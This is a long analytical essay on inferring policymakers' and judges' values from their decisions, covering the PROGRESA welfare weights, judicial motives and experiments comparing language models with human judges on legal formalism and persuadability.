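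If that assumption is wrong, the method can make a policymaker who favours a group appear to value an outcome instead. Björkegren and colleagues imagine a policymaker who wants to help needy households and judges need by a characteristic that also predicts how much of a grant a household will spend on food. If the analyst leaves that characteristic out of the welfare weights, the results may suggest that the policymaker values all households equally and cares about food.

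### Who counted for more

The score favoured households that were poor, large or headed by someone with little schooling, and most of this advantage remains after accounting for how much they gained. According to the published estimates, doubling a household's income lowers its welfare weight by about 12 percent, and each extra member raises it by about 11 percent. A household whose head completed middle school has about half the weight of an otherwise similar household whose head did not.

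Without accounting for the gains, the ranking appears to give an indigenous household about 1.8 times the weight of a similar non-indigenous one. Once the gains are included, the indigenous household's estimated weight is 0.17 log points, or about 16 percent, lower than the non-indigenous household's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 20 percent lower.

Under the published weights, a household whose welfare counts for less can still rank higher if its consumption grows more. Ignoring the small health and schooling terms, a non-indigenous household with the average gain in consumption (0.149 on the log scale) has a value of 1 + 6.07 × 0.149, or about 1.9. If an otherwise similar indigenous household gains 0.3, its value is about 2.8 before weighting and about 2.4 after a 16 percent reduction, which is still higher than the non-indigenous household's.

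The negative weight on indigenous households is not very secure. It became positive when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, when they used only whether each household was eligible instead of the full ranking, and when they assumed that the policy valued a single outcome. In most of these versions, the weight was still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households is therefore stronger than the evidence that the policy disfavoured them.

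The choice between pesos and logarithms determines which gains count as equal. Suppose two households each consume 20 pesos more, one starting from 100 pesos and the other from 200. Their gains are equal in pesos, but in logarithms the poorer household gains almost twice as much. An analyst can't tell from the ranking which unit is right, but the choice affects how they explain the poorer household's priority. An analyst who uses pesos will tend to attribute it to a higher welfare weight, and one who uses logarithms will attribute more of it to a larger gain.

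Families decide for themselves how to spend the money, so the estimated weights on outcomes show how the policy's values differ from theirs. If the policy valued consumption, health and schooling exactly as families do, every b would be zero, and the policy would just value giving them the money. The weight on consumption was 6.07, with an interval from 4.04 to 7.19, so the policy seems to value consumption more than families do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, suggest that the programme's designers may have worried that parents weren't spending enough on their children, but the ranking doesn't test this guess about motive.

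The estimates for children are much less precise. The weight on a missed school day was −0.48, with an interval from −1.33 to −0.03, and the weight on a sick day was −0.05, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.56. The article's text describes both intervals as including zero, but in its table the schooling interval just excludes it. The data are compatible with a policy that puts much more weight on missed school than parents do, or hardly more, and the direction of the difference for sickness is unknown.

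### Weights that nobody chose

Probably no official held these values. To build the score, the programme first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. It then used discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of characteristics that best separates two groups, to approximate this classification from facts such as occupation, language and housing materials. Community meetings reviewed the resulting lists but changed few classifications. A characteristic could therefore raise a household's score just because it was common among poor households. Less educated households may have a high implied weight for this reason, without anyone having decided that they deserved more.

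Officials also had to decide who was eligible before they could see the gains, which Björkegren and colleagues measured with a survey in November 1999. If officials expected every household to gain equally, their ranking would imply a weight on indigenous households about 1.8 times that on others. If they had foreseen the real gains, it would imply a weight 16 percent lower. The same problem arises with the bail judges who detain the same people but differ in their beliefs and objectives. Björkegren and colleagues accept that the implied weights can differ from the policymaker's preferences for this reason, and suggest that a policymaker who sees the results could change the policy.

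The weights also depend on earlier eligibility rules. The government had already limited the programme to poor villages, so the estimates describe only how it ranked households within them. The weight on income probably understates how far the programme as a whole favoured poor people, because the estimates leave out households in the villages it excluded.

McFadden's "as if" describes these results well. The weights summarise whom the programme favoured, given the transfers' actual effects. A machine that adopted them as its objective would pursue the side effects of a formula for predicting income as well as whatever the officials wanted.

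### Auditing a programme against its stated goals

Björkegren and colleagues propose using the method for a "value audit", which compares a programme's implied weights with its stated goals or with what the public wants. The audit doesn't require the weights to reflect anyone's motives. For example, a government that claims to treat ethnic groups equally might want to know that its formula unintentionally treats them unequally.

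PROGRESA's policy documents emphasised reducing poverty and improving the health and education of poor children. The higher weight on poor households fits the first goal. The audit offers little support for the other two, since health and schooling account for less than 1 percent of the programme's estimated value to the policymaker. But the programme also promoted health and schooling by requiring doctor's visits and school attendance, which the analysis omits for simplicity. Officials could have cared a great deal about schooling and relied on these requirements, rather than the ranking, to promote it.

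The method can also run in reverse, producing a ranking from chosen weights. A policy that kept the estimated household weights but valued only schooling would favour richer and smaller households. It would reduce missed school from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child each month, according to the model. Officials who wanted both to help the poorest and to keep children in school would have to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

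To compare the programme with public opinion, Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The residents also favoured poorer and less educated households, although the estimate for income was imprecise. They gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and cared more about children's health than the programme's ranking implied. A ranking based on their answers would have produced average outcomes similar to those of the real one, with 0.162 missed school days instead of 0.169. The survey took place more than two decades after the programme began, so it can't show whether the original score matched public opinion at the time. When the government revised the score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive, close to the residents' answer, but the extra weight on poor households shrank.

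Officials could run such an audit before adopting a policy, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that outsiders could do it without official permission. For example, a local charity might audit a proposed vaccine distribution plan and bring the results to a public hearing. The audit would show where the implied weights differ from the stated goals, but not which should take priority.

### Universities and financial aid

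Researchers have also tried to infer aims from spending without measuring what recipients gain. One method is *inverse optimisation*, which takes decisions as given and looks for an objective, constraints, or both that would make them optimal or nearly so (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, *Inverse Optimization*, 2021). *Revealing Objectives in University Financial Aid* applies it to 3,130 American colleges and universities, using federal data for 2021–22. The study assumes that each institution pursues four goals: giving aid to many students, directing it to those in need, raising the institution's prestige and controlling costs. It then estimates the weight each institution gives to each goal.

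Private nonprofit universities put 54.8 percent of the weight on prestige and awarded an average of $23,155 per student. Public universities put 59.7 percent on reaching many students and made more moderate awards, while for-profit institutions had mixed strategies. The study concludes that universities often use aid to improve their reputation instead of widening access.

Spending patterns can't fully support that conclusion about motive. A private university might make large awards because its tuition is high, or because donors gave money for scholarships. A public university might spread its aid thinly because its budget is small. Since inverse optimisation can explain a decision by either an objective or a constraint, a university that can't afford large awards may look the same as one that doesn't want to make them. The result also depends on which goals are listed, because the weight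 of any missing goal must go to one of the four on the list.

*From Non-Identifiability to Goal-Integrated Decision-Making in Parametric Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) shows that for a broad class of these models, the data usually do not determine a unique objective, even with several observations and a fixed scale for the weights. The precision of a figure such as 54.8 percent may therefore come from the analyst's assumptions.

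### What a court would have to measure

The method Björkegren and colleagues used to study PROGRESA would be hard to apply to a bail court. They estimated who gained most from the programme using its randomised introduction, and no court would jail people at random to measure how much each one loses. Comparing strict and lenient judges can help estimate the average effect of detention on defendants about whom the judges disagree, but estimating how that effect differs between, say, lone parents and other defendants would take far more data.

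Courts also lack a common scale for comparing the effects of their decisions. The Mexican households received nearly identical transfers, so the researchers could treat each transfer as costing the same. A week in jail may lead one defendant to lose a job but do little harm to another, and judges must weigh these harms against missed hearings and new crimes, which mostly harm other people. Some Mexican recipients shared the money with their neighbours, which would distort the weights mainly if some kinds of household shared more than others, whereas effects on other people are a large part of the reason for detaining anyone before trial.

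The English Bail Act creates a presumption in favour of release, which applies even to a defendant who would gain little from it. Bail is therefore not a scarce good that judges give to whoever would gain most. An analyst who read every release as a sign that the judge placed a high weight on the defendant's welfare would mistake a legal entitlement for a preference.

The method would suit other decisions in the same courthouse better. A county with fewer places on a drug treatment programme than eligible defendants, for example, could allocate the first places by lottery and measure who benefited. It could then infer its officials' welfare weights from how they filled the later places.

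## Written opinions and judges' own accounts of their motives

A county that rations places on a treatment programme could ask its officials to write down why they chose each defendant. Appeal judges already explain their rulings in written opinions. If such explanations are accurate, they could settle questions that the rulings leave open. For example, a judge who underestimates every defendant's risk by half and a judge who estimates risk correctly may detain the same people, but they would describe those people differently. How reliable these explanations are depends on what judges want and how much of it they could admit.

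### What judges want

During his Supreme Court confirmation, John Roberts compared judges to baseball umpires, who call balls and strikes according to the rules. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, told an audience in 2008 that the comparison was wrong and that various factors influence judges, as Wachter (2008) reports in *Posner On How Judges Think*. Posner had earlier answered the title question of his article *What Do Judges and Justices Maximize?* (1993) with the subtitle "The Same Thing Everybody Else Does".

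Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, develop that answer by treating the judge as a worker, who maximises a weighted sum of preferences and aversions. Written out, the sum might look like this:

One model of a judge's utility is U = w₁ × policy + w₂ × legalism + w₃ × reputation + w₄ × promotion − w₅ × effort − w₆ × friction with colleagues, where each w is the weight the judge gives that factor.

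"Legalism" here means following conventional legal principles. The formula is linear, like many reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning. But the evidence bears mostly on whether each weight is above zero, which is much easier to establish than its size.

Epstein and colleagues find that ideology influences decisions at every level of the federal courts, though less in the lower ones. They think only ideological division can explain why more than 60 percent of Supreme Court decisions have a dissent. But more than 30 percent are unanimous even though the justices differ widely in ideology, so other factors must matter too.

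*Estimating the Effect of Leisure on Judicial Performance* (Clark, Engst and Staton, 2018) uses the annual men's college basketball tournament as a natural experiment on federal appeals judges. It compares the change in work among judges whose old college was playing with the change among judges whose college wasn't, so any seasonal slowdown shared by all the judges cancels out. Judges whose college was playing drafted opinions more slowly, and the quality of their opinions fell.

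The desire for promotion also seems to affect judges' votes. *Courting the President* (Black and Owens, 2016) examines the appeals judges most likely to be nominated to the Supreme Court. While a seat was vacant, these judges voted in line with the president's preferences and ruled for the federal government more often than at other times. Black and Owens also examined judges who were not contenders over the same periods, which helps rule out unusual cases during vacancies as the explanation. In *Legal scholarship highlight*, their summary for a general audience, they conclude that vacancies cause ambitious judges to change their behaviour. The finding is an average, so it cannot show that ambition decided a particular vote.

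Effort and friction with colleagues matter most when a judge considers dissenting. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) points out that a judge must write the majority opinions assigned to them but never has to write a dissent. A dissent also makes more work for the judges in the majority, whose opinion grows by about 20 percent, and they may resent it. The benefits seem small, since judges rarely cite dissents. Epstein and colleagues therefore expected fewer dissents in courts with heavy caseloads and in small courts where the same judges often sit together. Their data on the federal appeals courts are consistent with both predictions.

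They also found dissents in 62 percent of Supreme Court cases but 2.6 percent of appeals court cases. This comparison is harder to interpret because the courts differ in more than workload. An appeals judge writes about 54 majority opinions a year and a Supreme Court justice eight to ten, but the Supreme Court also has nine members instead of the usual panel of three, and it takes more political cases. The study mostly assumes that judges want a good reputation, and it uses citations as a stand-in for reputation.

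If judges avoid dissenting, their votes are poor evidence of their views. Suppose a judge's disagreement with the majority is scored from 0 to 10, and the judge dissents above 4 in a quiet year and above 6 in a busy one. In a case that scores 5, the judge dissents in the quiet year and signs the majority opinion in the busy year. An analyst would think the judge's views had changed, when only the workload had. Epstein and colleagues cite research on how Justice Byron White's votes changed between the justices' first private vote and the published decision. When he began in the minority, he moved to the majority in 22.5 percent of cases, but when he began in the majority, he left it in only 3.3 percent. His colleagues may have persuaded him, or he may have thought the point wasn't worth a dissent, but either way he often signed reasoning that differed from his own initial reasoning.

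Few of the terms in the formula could appear in an opinion. Legal principles always can, and a policy preference can if the judge presents it as the purpose of a statute. A judge may even mention the burden on the courts. But no judge would write that she ruled for the government because she hoped to be appointed to a vacant Supreme Court seat, or that she sided with a colleague to avoid conflict.

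A private motive could lie behind the public reason judges give for the rules on *standing*, which determine who may bring a case in federal court. Judges derive these rules from Article III of the Constitution, but Epstein and colleagues argue that neither the text nor eighteenth-century practice dictates them, and that judges' wish to limit their own workload deserves serious consideration as a motive. If that wish did shape the rules, a system could learn everything judges have written about standing without finding it.

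### Moral reasoning by word count

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to measure judges' reasoning from the text alone. In *Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, Mainali, Meier and colleagues distinguish *consequentialist* reasoning, based on an act's results, from *deontological* reasoning, based on whether the act conforms to a moral norm. A deontological judge might treat any breach of contract as a broken promise, while a consequentialist judge might accept a breach that leaves the parties better off.

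The team trained a classifier on 14 consequentialist and 11 deontological papers in applied ethics, with each group cut into 100 pieces. They represented each piece by the frequency of its words and short phrases, adjusted for how common these were elsewhere. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives each word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up. It also has an "other" category, learned from philosophy papers with neither label. It correctly classified over 90 percent of the pieces held back from training. The team then applied it to US federal appeals court opinions from 1883 to 2013 and found that consequentialist reasoning increased over the period, with a jump in the 1930s.

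The 90 percent figure is for philosophy papers, and the team reports no similar test on hand-labelled opinions. The figure may be too high even for philosophy. Pieces of the same paper could be in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could succeed by recognising a paper's subject or an author's vocabulary. The team found and removed some clues of this kind, including words from a licence watermark and the word "fetus".

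The court paragraphs that the classifier labelled most confidently cast doubt on its accuracy. All three deontological examples contain the word "duty", but one is about "special dumping duties", a tax on imports. The consequentialist examples include a patent dispute over the meaning of "code" and an employment case about job codes. Mainali and colleagues acknowledge that the increase since the 1930s could reflect a growing number of cases about statutes, in which words such as "code" and "rule" are common. They also suggest the Great Depression and the legal realism movement, which saw law as a means to an end, as possible causes.

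Their ranking of judges has the same weakness. Neil Gorsuch ranked as the most consequentialist, at 92.4 percent, though he is better known for close reading of statutes than for weighing consequences. Kimberly Moore, Raymond Clevenger and Giles Rich, who all sat on the court that hears patent appeals, also ranked near the top. The classifier seems to have picked up subject matter and period at least as much as moral outlook. A current language model would easily distinguish import duties from moral duties, but its labels would still describe how judges justify their rulings, which may differ from how they reach them.

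### Facts that the court wrote up itself

In an early and widely noticed 2016 study, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used text to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and were right in nearly 80 percent of cases. But the text came from the court's own judgments, including its account of the facts. People who write up the facts may already know the ruling, and can choose details and phrasing that lead up to it. A model could detect those choices without being able to predict rulings from the papers the parties filed beforehand.

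In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken add that nobody can tell whether such a model's predictions rest on legal grounds or extraneous factors. The model finds correlations between words and outcomes, so it may miss a small but legally important difference in wording. They also warn that if every judge followed the predictions, the model's accuracy would rise to 100 percent and its mistakes would tend to become law.

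Judges also influence which texts a model is likely to learn from. In the federal appeals courts, the judges who decide a case also decide whether to designate the opinion as "published", which makes it binding precedent (Varsava 2024). The 2.6 percent dissent rate that Epstein and colleagues report covers appeals court cases in general, but the rate in a sample of published opinions was 7.8 percent. The two figures come from different periods and counting methods, but if a model were trained only on published opinions, dissent would probably be more common in its training data than in appeals court cases overall.

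### Magistrates who pass the buck

Appeal judges have time to construct an argument, but the English magistrates who rule on bail usually decide quickly. The law expects them to consider all the relevant information. To test whether they do, the psychologist Mandeep Dhami compared two models of bail decisions in two courts in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003). One model gives every fact a weight and adds up the weights, as due process would suggest. The other, the *matching heuristic*, goes through a few facts in order and stops at the first that points to a punitive decision.

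For example, suppose the first fact in the heuristic is whether the prosecutor opposes bail. If so, the heuristic immediately predicts a punitive ruling, even if the defendant has a steady job, a family nearby and a clean record. In the weighing model, those facts could outweigh the prosecutor's objection.

The heuristic predicted rulings better in both courts. Dhami found that magistrates relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which she called "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case, which suggests that the magistrates were not responding to the facts indirectly by following them.

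Dhami also sent more than 80 magistrates from 44 courts 27 hypothetical cases, plus duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, only a third of the magistrates were consistent, though they were highly confident in their decisions. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because a magistrate had to rule the same way on both versions of all seven cases to count as consistent. Someone who did so for 85 percent of cases would do so for all seven only about a third of the time.

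Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared the heuristic with weighing models on 639 traffic court files, fitting the models to some cases and testing them on others. The heuristic did nearly as well as weighing, but they did not reproduce the advantage Dhami had found for it. Sentencing a driver is a different task from setting bail, so this doesn't refute Dhami's finding. But when two models predict almost equally well, we can't tell from the rulings which of them resembles the judge's thinking.

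Following the prosecutor can also be reasonable. Given the presumption of release, a magistrate who hears no objection to bail has little reason to refuse it. Automatic agreement is harder to defend when the prosecutor objects. A magistrate who weighed the whole file and one who copied the prosecutor's request could then give identical rulings, both stating that there are substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would fail to surrender.

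### Can a prediction have reasons?

A modern language model can write a legal justification for almost any ruling, but the philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that this doesn't answer Bex and Prakken's complaint that text models can't explain themselves in legal terms. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Afrouzi, 2024), he imagines a "syntax monster" that uses every statistical regularity in legal writing to predict, from the documents in a case, the exact words of the judgment a human judge would have written. The court then issues the prediction as its ruling.

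Suppose the judgment orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The judgment contains legal reasons, but the monster didn't use them to decide. It produced both the order and the reasons because certain patterns of words tend to follow others. This explains the order but isn't even an attempt to justify it. Afrouzi thinks Tom could laugh and walk away, as he could if a human judge had given a missed lunch as the reason.

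The argument depends on two premises. The first is that a valid judgment, in any legal system worth having, needs both a correct outcome and a rationale on which the decision was actually based. The second is that systems that learn from data always decide by correlation. Greater accuracy would not answer the argument, because Afrouzi already assumes perfect accuracy. He also accepts that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody demands a justification for a forecast.

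The law professor Eugene Volokh disagrees and argues that persuasive written reasons are enough. Afrouzi replies that many cases have no obviously right answer, so a ruling gets some of its authority from how the court reached it. A court that decided by word patterns and attached reasons afterwards would lose that authority. A human judge could restore it by reconsidering each case from scratch, but that would make the machine's ruling unnecessary.

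Human judges may also decide first and find their reasons later. Dhami's magistrates seem to have done nearly this, and asylum judges do too if football results affect their rulings. Afrouzi replies that if human judgments also lack a genuine rationale, that discredits human judging but doesn't justify machine judging. He adds that we can only suspect a human judge of giving false reasons, whereas we know how the machine works. He finds juries a harder case, because they give no reasons and jurors may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that each juror still has a rationale, or that juries decide only questions of fact, but he isn't sure either reply works.

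His first answer is fair, but if real judges often fall short of the requirement, a court choosing between a judge and a machine needs to know how often each falls short and how easily anyone would notice. Afrouzi's argument can't settle either question, because it compares the machine with a judge whose reasons are genuine.

The second premise is more doubtful. Afrouzi describes the machine in terms of its statistics and the judge in terms of conscious reasoning, although one could also describe the judge in terms of neurons. He defends this difference by arguing that mental phenomena can't be reduced to brain processes, while an algorithm can be reduced to its circuits. Someone who thinks a network could represent a legal reason, and that the representation could cause its ruling, will reject that argument.

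The premise fits imitation learning best. Afrouzi says that when such a system appears to decide a case, it is only predicting what people would regard as correct. A bail system with an explicit objective could give a different answer to Tom's question. It could output that a missed appearance is weighted as one and a half times as bad as a needless detention and that, given this defendant's risk, detention would do more harm than release. A lawyer could at least dispute that answer. Afrouzi could reply that the weighting came from correlations in past rulings. But judges also acquire much of their sense of proportion from earlier cases, and people don't conclude from this that judges have no reasons.

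### Stated reasons as hypotheses

An analyst can test the reason stated in an opinion by using it to predict rulings in other cases. If a magistrate detains people because they might not return to court, a reliable escort service should lead her to release more of them. If her rulings stay the same after the service starts, the risk of flight was probably not her main concern, or she doesn't trust the escorts. Her written estimates of that risk, with and without an escort, would help separate these explanations.

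Opinions can also help an analyst choose assumptions. Rambachan's test of bail judges requires the analyst to list the facts that may affect how a judge weighs the two kinds of mistake. If judges repeatedly write that detention would leave children without a parent, the analyst has reason to add parenthood to the list. A fact's absence from the opinions is a much weaker reason to leave it out, because a judge who is harsher towards Black defendants will not write that down.

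Judges mostly write what they can defend in public and before a higher court. Those written reasons may be more useful than the judges' motives to an engineer who wants a system to follow the law, since no court would want a machine to copy a judge's ambition or personal interests. But these can still affect rulings, and if the engineer trains the system on rulings and uses the opinions to check what it has learned, the check will miss their influence.

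## Experiments that compare language models with human judges

Researchers can use experiments to look for influences that judges may leave out of their written reasons. They prepare several versions of one case file that differ in a single detail, give each judge one version at random, and compare the rulings. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the rulings can be attributed to that detail. Court records are harder to interpret because defendants differ in many ways at once, and an analyst has to infer which differences mattered.

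A *two-by-two design* varies two details at once. Suppose 40 judges decide the same appeal, ten for each combination of a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a helpful or unhelpful precedent. If 16 of the 20 judges who read about the unsympathetic defendant uphold the conviction, but only eight of the other 20 do, sympathy changed the rate by 40 percentage points. Regrouping the same rulings by precedent shows how much precedent mattered. The design measures each detail's effect on the group, but it can't show what moved any one judge, because each judge sees only one version. It also can't show whether a detail changed the judges' beliefs or their aims.

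### A war-crimes appeal before 31 federal judges

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) used this design with 31 US federal judges. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs were fictitious and focused on one simple issue of law. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, a difference with no legal relevance. The experiment also varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision.

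The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the rates at which they upheld the decisions against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. Law professors who answered a survey had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's characteristics, so someone who relied only on those reasons would have wrongly concluded that the precedent mattered more.

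Only about 15 judges read about each defendant, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The finding that precedent had no effect on the judges is better established. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal, varied the strength of the precedents, and again found no effect. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, call the effect of law in such experiments "puzzlingly weak", though few researchers have measured it directly.

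Law students behaved quite differently in the same experiment. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports on 91 students from elite US law schools, whose decisions followed the law and showed little sign of sympathy. The students also consulted the documents in a different pattern and gave different written reasons for their decisions.

### GPT-4o on the same appeal

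*Judge AI* (Eric Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings, but sympathy did not. This matched the students' pattern and was the opposite of the judges'.

Posner and Saran then tried prompts meant to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another language model drafted and the two lightly edited, describes some of these prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. Even when the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant. The first version of *Judge AI* reported little success with such prompts, and an October 2025 revision reported none.

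A few failed prompts can't establish the summary's suggestion that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, because further training might change the behaviour without changing the architecture. Eric Posner gave a more plausible explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind it. The reasons judges wrote in the war-crimes experiment are official stories of this kind. But language models probably also train on scholarship that describes judges' motives at length, so his explanation may be incomplete.

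The models' formalism also depends on the question. American courts often have to decide whether someone behaved reasonably, which calls for ordinary judgement more than for precedent. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 26 models and found that the models' answers generally tracked those of human participants. This doesn't show that the models' answers would track those of judges, since Holste and Spamann report that lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks.

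Posner and Saran's main experiment tests only whether GPT-4o acts on judges' motives by default. Their prompt about a panel of judges is a small test of whether it can describe those motives. GPT-4o failed that test, but so did the law professors who expected precedent to matter more. Posner and Saran did not train the model on anyone's rulings, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on a judge's record could imitate that judge's motives.

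### A car accident and two states' laws

In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used newer models to repeat another experiment first run on judges. In the original experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. Each judge had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, one of which would cap the damages.

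As Klerman and Spamann explain, the experiment varied three things. The judge sat either in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people involved lived in the other state. The more sympathetic person was either the one injured or the one being sued. Lawyers call Wyoming's approach a *rule* and South Dakota's a *standard*, because South Dakota's leaves more to the judge's discretion.

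Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the rulings, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no effect of sympathy in the accident case, whereas sympathy did sway judges in the war-crimes appeal. The law had little detectable influence in either case.

By Posner and Saran's count, the judges followed the law 52 percent of the time and GPT-5 followed it every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did. GPT-5 therefore differs from the judges mostly in how strictly it applies the law. A system that ignores sympathy would not differ from the judges in that respect in this experiment.

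### Mistakes or fairness

A compliance rate of 52 percent is about what tossing a coin would produce, but judges could also reach it by following a consistent policy. A judge who always awarded full compensation would comply in the half of the versions where the correct law has no cap. A judge who always applied the law of the place where the accident happened would comply in every Wyoming version and no South Dakota version, which is also half.

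The judges' rulings showed signs of both policies. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) found that judges somewhat favoured the injured person under both the rule and the standard, and that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to follow the law of the accident state instead.

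Awarding full compensation is consistent with believing that injured people should recover their whole loss, whatever the legislature decided. A judge who did so would be acting on a general view of what victims deserve, since it made no difference which party was sympathetic. Applying the wrong state's method looks more like habit or a mistake. Federal judges usually have law clerks to research such questions, and Posner said in his lecture that some of the judges in this experiment made factual or legal errors.

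Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but accept that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the law allows. In *Judge AI* they go further, arguing that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" (quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton), because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also reason that because GPT-4o ruled like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

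The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds, because sensitivity to a war-crimes defendant's character may not be one of the many ways in which judges are better than students. The appeal depended on an issue of law, and nobody has shown that the judges who responded to the defendant's character reached fairer results. The argument for departing from the law fits the accident case better, because a judge could openly defend full compensation as fair.

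A researcher could separate mistakes from fairness by moving the accident to the state with the cap. If judges in South Dakota then mistakenly applied the law of the accident state, the injured person would get less money. A judge who misunderstands South Dakota law would still make this mistake, while a judge who wants full compensation would switch to the other state's law. The original experiment included both versions, but each judge saw only one, and only seven or eight judges saw each of the eight combinations of forum, accident location and sympathy.

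### Harder questions and better advocates

The choice-of-law experiment scores each ruling as right or wrong, but appeal judges often disagree about what the law requires. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied how models decide disputed legal questions when advocates argue both sides. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model configurations acted as judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

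In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, written by different advocate models. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half its trials. For a pair of advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials, they define persuadability as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

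Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to about 0.20, so the more persuasive advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of trials. The average was around 0.10 to 0.13 for the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) and between 0.16 and 0.20 for two versions of DeepSeek. In the most uneven pairings, the more persuasive advocate won from 63 to over 90 percent of trials, depending on the judge model.

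A low score can mean that a model relies on its own analysis, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored only 0.09 with minimal reasoning. In further trials, Suttle and Lillis changed the order of the arguments or presented only one side. They found signs that some low-scoring models failed to distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

They also gave the advocate models a summary of the points that lawyers had made in the real case, to separate the content of an argument from its presentation. If weaker advocates lost because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap with stronger ones. Average persuadability changed little for most judge models, which suggests that presentation matters as well as content.

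Judges should respond to good arguments, so some persuadability is desirable. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges in the same way, so their results don't show that models are easier to sway than people. The results do limit what we can conclude from the experiments on formalism. A model may follow a clear rule every time and still decide a disputed question differently because a better advocate wrote one side's argument. Its perfect compliance in the accident case therefore doesn't show that it pursues a settled legal objective in harder cases.

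### Playing a particular judge

According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), models also disagree with each other much less than humans do on legal questions, even across different model families, settings and prompts. By default, a model therefore can't reproduce the differences between magistrates in a place like Harris County. To simulate one judge, a researcher has to give the model some information about that judge.

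Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, did this for US Supreme Court justices without naming them. With a law professor's help, they wrote fourteen questions about an opinion's legal philosophy, such as whether it leans towards natural law, which ties law to morality, or legal positivism, which treats law as a matter of social fact. Language models answered these questions about each justice's past opinions, and the team combined the answers into a profile. Another model then used the profile, the facts of a case and a yes-or-no legal question to predict how the justice had answered.

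The models were good at reading opinions but worse at predicting answers. The best model agreed with three law-trained annotators on how to read an opinion nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (69 percent of the time). The prediction test used 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers. Without a profile, a model can't distinguish the two authors, so it scores 50 percent. With profiles, ten models averaged 61.7 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 71.2 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.5 percent.

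Most of the errors were about dissenters. With profiles, the models correctly predicted 83 percent of the majority authors' answers but only 41 percent of the dissenters', which is worse than guessing. Without profiles, they had given the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, so the profiles helped them predict dissents.

That 91 percent is suspiciously high. The Court decided these cases between 2005 and 2025, and the models may have recognised many of them. Zheng and colleagues argue that because they withheld the justice's name, a correct prediction must come from reasoning about the profile. But a model that recognises a case may also have memorised who dissented, and could work out from the profile which justice it describes. Testing only on cases the Court decided after the models were trained would rule this out.

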